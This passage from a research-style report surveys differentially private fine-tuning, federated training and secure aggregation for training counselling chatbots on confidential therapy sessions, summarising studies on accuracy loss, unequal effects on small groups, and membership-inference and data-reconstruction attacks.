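A privately trained model may also make false claims about material it has failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model from 2021, on Wikipedia articles that included newly written ones about AI, then asked it to write those articles. An automatic checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before any training on the articles. The private models spread probability over more possible next words,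 which made wrong words more likely. But private fine-tuning did not measurably damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

### The long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect differentially private training to reduce accuracy on rare cases. The theory concerns classification, in which a model assigns a label to each example. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few kinds are common, and the rest form a long tail of kinds that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

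When the training data contains only one example of a kind, it doesn't show whether that kind will appear again. Memorising the example's label improves the model's accuracy on later cases if the kind turns up about once in every dataset of that size, and does little harm if the example was a one-off. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise the label in either case. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the model gets it right with the example in the training data but probably wouldn't without it. Differential privacy limits this kind of influence.

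Failing to fit rare examples can make a model considerably less accurate. In one of Feldman's calculations, a dataset has 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of each kind proportional to one divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

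Feldman also proves how strongly privacy restricts the learner. For an example that is the only one of its kind,

Pr[correct label] ≤ e^ε · p + δ

where p is the chance of the best guess from the rest of the data. With ten equally likely labels, p is 10%, so at ε = 1 the model can be right at most about 27% of the time. At ε = 7 the bound is far above 100% and proves nothing. A model that does badly on rare cases at ε = 7 does so because of how the algorithm clips and adds noise, and a better algorithm might avoid some of the loss. The formula also suggests why private fine-tuning should do less harm to a capable model than private training from scratch. If general knowledge already makes the right response a likely guess, p is high and there is less to memorise.

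*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first test of this theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites that study's results and experiments on images as support, but warns that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features, which might include a client with two uncommon problems. The theory fits counselling only loosely, because it deals with labels that are either right or wrong, while a counsellor can usually choose among several good replies.

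### Groups with few examples

The same reasoning predicts that small groups lose more accuracy than large ones. Feldman compares two equally varied groups, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. If memorisation is limited about as much as it would be under a budget of ε = 1.8, the larger group loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and the smaller group loses 3.5.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that private training widened existing accuracy gaps, such as the gap between white and Black faces in a model that classified gender. They found similar effects in models that classified the sentiment of text. Unusual examples tend to produce large gradients, so clipping shrinks those gradients more and reduces what the model learns from them.

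*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the under-represented one. But on two other datasets, including one in which women were the minority, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. The loss also depends on how hard a group's examples are to learn, not only on how many there are.

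Groups that lose accuracy may also get less privacy. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each training example. In a standard set of small photographs, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest accuracy.

*SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that PATE has less unequal effects. In PATE, several models learn from separate parts of the private data, and a final model learns from their noisy votes. Feldman suggests another remedy, giving small groups a larger privacy budget. In counselling, this would weaken protection for clients who may already be the easiest to recognise from their stories, such as speakers of a minority language. None of these studies used counselling conversations, so the size of the effect in counselling is unknown.

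### PrivMedChat

The fullest test on conversations with professionals is *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), which fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on doctors' replies to patients in MedDialog, a large public collection of online consultations. Bhujel then trained a second model to score the doctors' replies above ones that a language model had written in the role of a non-expert. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the chatbot to write replies that the second model scored highly. Bhujel applied clipping and noise in all three stages.

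The table compares the resulting models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the doctors' replies, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The other columns show accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions whose answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe".

| Model | Perplexity | All questions | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
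|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning | 37.3 | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 7 | 24.3 | 55.0% | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | 25.3 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 24.5 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

Private training kept roughly 70 to 75% of the improvement in perplexity. Models trained at ε = 1 did almost as well as those at ε = 7, so a developer could have chosen the lower ε, which gives a much stronger privacy guarantee, with almost no loss of performance on this measure.

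Much of what the private models learned may have been the doctors' style. In one example, someone asks about the prospects of a father who is coming out of a coma after his heart stopped. The original Llama's reply is sympathetic and cautiously optimistic. The private model's reply begins with "Thank you for your query", a stock phrase that a model can learn from many online consultations, and bluntly states that the father may not survive. It also describes him as breathing on his own with the help of a machine. The doctor's reply gave the same poor prognosis but encouraged the family to keep hoping.

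The private models nearly always answered "yes" to the research questions, although "no" was the right answer to about a third of them. Bhujel attributes this bias towards the majority class to the noise, but Llama was even more biased before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning largely corrected the bias and private fine-tuning barely did, so the noise seems to have prevented the correction rather than caused the bias. A developer who hoped to use private sessions to stop a chatbot from giving too much advice could run into the same problem.

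Perplexity might not reveal such a failure. When Ramesh and colleagues compared models on science articles, the differentially private models often predicted the text better but generated more false claims.

Three language models also scored the chatbots' replies. PrivMedChat averaged 2.86 overall at ε = 7, compared with 2.48 for private fine-tuning alone and 2.40 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also scored highest on safety and empathy. Of the three, only PrivMedChat had gone through reinforcement learning, so its lead doesn't mean that privacy improved the replies. Bhujel also trained a model with reinforcement learning and no privacy, but the published scores from these judges don't include it.

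The headline figure overstates the guarantee. Bhujel adds the budgets of the three stages to get the total, but lists ε = 7 for each stage, so the total is 21 and the corresponding factor is about 1.3 billion. At the strictest setting, the total would be 3 and the factor about 20. The guarantee also covers only one training example, so a patient who contributed several has less protection. And MedDialog was already public, so Llama may have been pretrained on some of the consultations, which private fine-tuning can't undo. Sessions from a clinic's own archive would largely avoid this problem, because they were never on the web.

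Simulated attacks on the models didn't show a clear benefit from the noise. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular text was in the training data, which could reveal that a person was a clinic's patient. Six such attacks scored 0.51 to 0.56 on the private models and 0.52 to 0.55 on the ordinary fine-tuned one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attempts to extract 25 secrets planted in the data failed on every model. Three passes through the data may have been too few for even the ordinary model to memorise much.

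### How much leaks in practice

Attacks work better on models that have memorised more. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, added a sentence containing a secret code to a set of Wikipedia text, repeating it about 90 times so that it made up 0.25% of the examples. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, GPT-2 could reproduce the code in full. Private training greatly reduced this risk, even with a fairly large privacy budget. With so many copies, the formal guarantee for all of them together was practically meaningless, but the noise still protected the code.

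Du and colleagues also compared ways of fine-tuning. Updating all the weights gave the best balance of privacy and performance. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, preserved performance well. P-tuning and prefix-tuning train extra inputs to the model. P-tuning leaked less, but prefix-tuning lost so much performance under differentially private training that Du and colleagues advise against it. They tested only two sizes of GPT-2, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

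Das and colleagues found that LoRA without added noise protected sensitive details almost as well as private training did, with much less computation. They fine-tuned models from four families on simulated customer-service chats and invented biographies, and measured how well the models could predict details such as names and order numbers. Du and colleagues, in contrast, found that LoRA without noise was prone to extreme memorisation. The difference may come from how often the secrets appeared in the training data, but a developer can't rely on LoRA alone to protect clients, and it offers no formal guarantee against new attacks.

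Two models with the same formal guarantee can leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues trained many models at each privacy budget, varying batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and kept those that performed well. One dataset described invented authors. At ε = 8, some Llama 2 models trained on it revealed an author's genre more than 80% of the time when asked, while others rarely did. The researchers had enlarged this dataset by paraphrasing it, so several records could contain the same secret while the guarantee covered only one record. This was true of all the models they compared, so it can't explain the differences between them.

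The settings that improved performance also tended to increase leakage. A regulator therefore couldn't test one model at ε = 8, find it safe and approve every other model with the same privacy budget. A clinic would have to test its own finished model by attacking it, as well as check the mathematics.

Better algorithms can recover some of the lost performance. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to adjust the clipping and noise during training. They tested it on about 100,000 hospital records of patients with diabetes, converted into paragraphs of text. It lowered perplexity by an average of 5.4% compared with seven other private methods at the same privacy budget. However, the controller uses statistics computed from the private records before noise is added, and the paper's privacy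 accounting doesn't appear to include this. The paragraphs also follow a template, so they are much more predictable than conversation.

### A model trained privately from the start

Private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Google avoided this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, by using private training throughout, on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. The model's privacy budget is at most ε = 2, with a δ of about 1 in 9 billion.

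The guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. A transcript of an hour of therapy would fill several sequences, and if it filled eight, the guarantee for the whole session would weaken to ε = 16. Google's sampling could also repeat a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

Google tested the model for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them with the next 50. Google found no exact or near copies. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some passages.

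Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and 6% for the largest GPT-2, from 2019. Google concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues, who still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026, found a similar gap in factual accuracy. When the models wrote articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for the ordinary Gemma model and 39.1% for GPT-2, which was released before the articles existed.

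A counselling chatbot needs to be much more capable than this. For now, the practical choice is to fine-tune a strong public model on confidential sessions with differential privacy, although the privacy guarantee then covers only those sessions.

### Whether a limit on leakage is enough

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) object in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that differential privacy protects records, while people care about the setting in which they spoke. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should move only in ways that fit the situation where someone shared it. In one of their examples, a man named Bob texts a support line during a mental health crisis. The counsellor may alert others if Bob is in danger but otherwise may not repeat what he wrote. Training a public chatbot on his messages moves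 them into a different setting, even if no single message has much effect on the model.

A secret can also be spread across several records, but differentially private training protects each record separately. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob then discusses it with someone else. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave the divorce in Bob's messages. In counselling, a husband, a wife and their adult daughter might each discuss the same affair with a different therapist. The guarantee weakens with every record that mentions the affair, even though the affair is just as private when three people know about it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train public models only on text that people meant for the public, which would exclude therapy sessions however well a clinic disguised them.

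The best reply builds on points that Brown and colleagues concede. The formal guarantee of differential privacy holds however records are connected, and training with it protects people better than training without it. It gives a client nearly the protection she would have had by withholding her own record. They also accept that differential privacy works best when a person's secrets stay within that person's own data, as in a private search history. Therapy is closer to that case than group chats are, because a clinic knows which sessions belong to which client and can protect them as one record. It could even group the records of a family, though this would require more noise.

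Another possible answer is to protect only sensitive details and the surrounding words that could reveal them, as *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) proposes. This leaves the model freer to learn from everything else. But a person or program has to identify those words first, and Brown and colleagues argue that software can't do this reliably. In a therapy session, most of the transcript might need protection.

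Brown and colleagues see more promise in taking a model trained on public text and fine-tuning it on a person's private data for that person's use alone. A client's own chatbot could then learn from her sessions without revealing them to anyone else. However, it would not learn from other people's therapy, and developers want the sessions mainly for that kind of learning.

None of these replies settles whether a company may use the sessions at all. That depends on what the clients agreed to, and a small ε would not have addressed the objections of Crisis Text Line's critics.

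## Federated training across institutions

Few clinics hold enough sessions for differentially private training to work well. Federated training lets several clinics train a model together without pooling their records. Each clinic trains a copy on its own computers and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. In some experiments, models trained this way perform nearly as well as models trained on pooled records, but those experiments used public posts, clinical notes or synthetic conversations. The changes a clinic sends out can also reveal some of the text it trained on.

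### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the standard method, federated averaging, for data on people's phones. With clinics, one round has four steps:

1. A server sends every clinic a copy of the current model.
2. Each clinic trains its copy on its own records, often for several passes.
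3. Each clinic returns its new weights, or just the changes, which researchers call an update.
4. The server averages the clinics' weights in proportion to their numbers of records and starts the next round from the result.

The averaging step is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ stands for the weights from clinic k, nₖ for its number of records, and n for the total number of records.

Suppose one weight in the model starts the round at 0.40. Clinic A has 6,000 sessions, and training on them moves the weight to 0.60. Clinic B has 3,000 sessions and moves it to 0.50, while clinic C has 1,000 and moves it to 0.10. The new weight is

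0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.52

The server does the same for every other weight. Training on Clinic C's sessions produced a much lower value, but the weight rose because the other clinics have nine times as many sessions. If the server had counted the three clinics equally, the average would have been 0.40, and the weight wouldn't have changed.

The clinics have to start each round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small image models that had started from different random weights, and the averaged model performed badly. When the two models shared a starting point, their average fitted the full data better than either model did.

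### What the clinics still have to settle

Training a model on a clinic's own computers still uses its clients' data, so in Europe the clinic needs a legal basis for it. The EU's data protection supervisor and the Spanish regulator make this point in *Tech dispatch federated learning* (2025). The British regulator, the ICO, gives a similar warning in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). The limits on a client's consent still apply when the recording stays at the clinic, and withdrawal of consent is even harder to honour once other clinics also have the model.

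The European Union document also warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. If an update contains personal data, a clinic that sends it is disclosing that data and needs a basis for the disclosure too.

Federated training also can't supply conversations that nobody recorded.

### Experiments on posts and clinical notes

Classification is the easiest task to test. In *FedMentalCare*, Sarwar (2025) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to decide whether passages from Reddit posts expressed stress. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. BERT scored 80.4 with three simulated sites, 81.9 with central training and 79.5 with one site. RoBERTa, a similar model, lost more from federated training, scoring 77.9 compared with 82.4 when trained centrally. All the passages came from one dataset of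 3,553, so the sites probably differed much less than real clinics do.

In *FedMentor*, Sarwar and Dipta (2025) made three sites less alike by giving each a different public dataset, one about stress, one about feeling like a burden or not belonging, and one about wellness. The sites trained small models to generate text, and each site added noise to its update. The abstract describes the results as close to central training, but the main table shows a large gap in how much the generated text overlapped with reference text. On the stress data, with a few examples in the prompt, the smallest model scored 13.3 after central training and 3.3 after federated training. It scored 3.1 after federated training without noise, so the noise didn't cause the gap.

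The best evidence from separate institutions concerns clinical notes. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to find terms such as drugs and tests in notes and to link related terms. They used existing research datasets, including notes from a Boston hospital and a Texas physicians' group, and simulated the network between sites. With three sites, the federated model's F1 for finding terms in the Boston notes was 80.3, compared with 84.0 for central training and 77.5 for training at one site. For linking terms, the federated model scored 77.1, compared with 65.6 for the one-site models.

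The one-site scores are averages over models each trained at a single site, including models trained without any Boston notes, so a hospital can't tell from them whether joining a federation would beat training on its own notes. The benefit is clearer for a hospital with little labelled data. On 291 sentences from four patients' records at Yale, the federated model scored 73.0 without any training on Yale notes, compared with 39.7 for the original Llama and 73.3 for a centrally trained version.

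Li and colleagues also simulated ten sites by dividing the notes at random. A smaller model trained across these sites scored 3.9 points below central training at finding terms and 7.5 points below at linking them. Ten real hospitals would probably be harder to combine, because random division makes the simulated sites nearly identical.

### Experiments on conversation

Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, trained a chatbot to hold counselling conversations. Language models wrote the training data, about 5,700 sessions in Chinese, which the researchers divided by topic among ten simulated sites. In a smaller test with 100 sessions per site, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's replies on four qualities, with a maximum possible average of 2.25. The base model scored 1.97. The chatbot scored 1.99 after training at one site, 2.06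 after training across six sites that shared a topic, and 2.13 after training across six sites with different topics.

A wider range of topics seems to have helped, but the differences are small. The test has no score for central training on the same sessions, so it can't show how much federated training lowered performance. The same language models wrote every site's sessions, so the sites differed in topic but not in how their counsellors worked.

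No known published study has trained a conversational model on real sessions held at separate institutions. Xue and colleagues describe earlier federated work on mental health as mostly classification.

The table shows the main comparisons. Each row has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Task | Sites | Federated | Central | One site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
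| Sarwar | Classifying posts as stressed or not | 3, from one dataset | 80.4 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| Sarwar and Dipta | Generating text from posts about stress | 3 public datasets | 3.3 | 13.3 | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Finding terms in clinical notes | 3 existing datasets | 80.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Xue and colleagues | Counselling conversation | 6, from synthetic sessions | 2.13 | Not reported | 1.99 |

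### When clinics differ

*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* notes that institutions differ in their clinical settings, record systems and data quality. Their therapists also use different methods. Suppose clinic C in the earlier example treats trauma with prolonged exposure, while clinics A and B offer supportive counselling. The shared model will lean towards comforting clients, which can disrupt clinic C's exposure therapy.

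Adding a site can make the model worse for a site already taking part. When Li and colleagues went from two sites to three, the federated model's score for finding terms in the Boston notes fell from 85.0 to 80.3. With central training, the score fell less, from 85.6 to 84.0. Mixing different kinds of notes explains some of the federated model's drop, and averaging across sites probably explains much of the rest.

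LoRA, which all four studies used to keep updates small, can make the average less accurate. It changes the model by the product of two matrices, and Li and colleagues averaged each matrix separately across sites. If one site's matrices were the single numbers 1 and 1, and another's were 3 and 3, their products would average 5, but the product of the averages would be 4. But LoRA also cut the data each site sent by more than 99%, and training needed only about 14 gigabytes of graphics card memory.

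An improved version of the method gives more weight to sites whose models do well on a small test set, perhaps five notes, held by the server. With three sites, it scored 80.3 on the Boston notes, compared with 80.9 for the simpler version. It could also give too little weight to a clinic with unusual clients, because five notes are unlikely to include anyone like them. Each clinic could instead train the shared model a little further on its own sessions before using it.

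Bad data is also harder to find when nobody can compare the clinics' records, as the European Union document notes. Therapy transcripts often contain errors, and in a federation each clinic would have to check its own transcripts.

### How an update can reveal a session

Many language models store a row of numbers for each token they can read. In some of them, training on a session changes only the rows for tokens that appear in it, so anyone who receives the update can list the session's words. The recipient can also test a guessed sentence by checking whether training on it would have produced part of the update.

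Most earlier attacks on text assumed that the server received each participant's update separately. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that another participant can recover text from only the average of those updates. In a favourable case, the attack recovered 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word. A clinic in a federation would therefore have to trust the other clinics as well as the server.

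The texts were film reviews, emails and medical articles, and the models were small or several years old. Recovery fell towards zero as the average combined more text, and passages of about 100 tokens were much harder to recover than short ones. The attack also relied on updates to all of a model's weights, and LoRA updates may reveal less. But *TIGER* (2026) cautions that the real risk can look smaller than it is when existing attacks fail.

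### Secure aggregation and noise

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which each pair of participants secretly agrees on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

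For example, let the updates from clinics A, B and C be 5, 2 and −1. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 7, and B and C on 12. The clinics then send

- A: 5 + 40 + 7 = 52
- B: 2 − 40 + 12 = −26
- C: −1 − 7 − 12 = −20

These add up to 6, the same total as the original updates. The real method also wraps the numbers around within a fixed range, so each one looks completely random to the server.

With about 1,000 participants, each sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without this protection. By the same formula, three clinics with large updates would each send only about 13% more. Another approach encrypts the updates so the server can add them up without decrypting each one. According to *SafeLM* (2026), this made a round take 18.6 times as long on an ordinary processor, though graphics cards could reduce that to about three times. Adding noise made a round only 4% longer.

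Secure aggregation protects a small federation less than a large one. With two clinics, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, and with three, any two can cooperate to get the third's. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) also warns that a sum from a few institutions may still contain recoverable information. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs only the average, so hiding the individual updates wouldn't stop it.

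Hiding the updates also makes it harder for the server to detect faulty or malicious ones, according to *CQSA* (2026). For the same reason, methods that inspect each site's model can't use secure aggregation (*FedReason*, 2026). That would include the version from Li and colleagues that tests every site's model before averaging. Clinics may have to choose between hiding their updates from the server and letting it adjust for differences between them.

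Noise limits what anyone can learn from a single update or from the sum of updates. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered no exact sentences at any noise level they tested. Clipping alone made no difference. In the experiments on clinical notes, small amounts of noise hardly affected accuracy, and the largest amount lowered F1 by about 5%. Neither study measured protection and accuracy together, so it is unclear how much accuracy clinics would lose by adding enough noise to stop the attack.

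The amount of noise needed also depends on whether it must hide one person's data or a whole participant's. On phones, a participant is usually one person, but a clinic may have thousands of clients. Xue and colleagues set out to hide each participant's whole contribution, at a privacy budget of ε = 1. They limited the length of the whole update to 1, yet their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 for every trained weight. Noise that strong should have ruined the chatbot, but it performed well. The noise also barely weakened a membership inference attack, which scored 0.72 with it and 0.74 without it, where 0.5 is guessing. The experiment therefore probably used much less noise than the formula requires.

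Most federated health systems offer no formal privacy guarantee, according to a review cited in *Fed-XLM-R*, a paper on a system that sorts mental health requests by urgency.

### Taking the training to the data

In a secure research environment, the records stay in one controlled computer system, researchers bring their training program to them, and staff check whatever leaves. This avoids sending updates between institutions. Federated training also brings the program to the records, but at several places at once, and the European Union document describes it as "compute-to-data".

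With all the records in one secure environment, researchers can compare their quality and train on them together, so they lose no accuracy to averaging models trained separately at each institution. But someone first has to gather the records there, and a single breach could expose them all. A secure environment suits a health service that already holds its records centrally, while institutions that can't or won't send their records anywhere are better served by federated training.

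A hospital can also train a model entirely in-house. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes a model trained this way on 14,479 physician letters from a radiation oncology department. The model learned the department's style, including signatures with the doctors' correct titles. It may also have learned details about patients, which would matter if the hospital shared the model.
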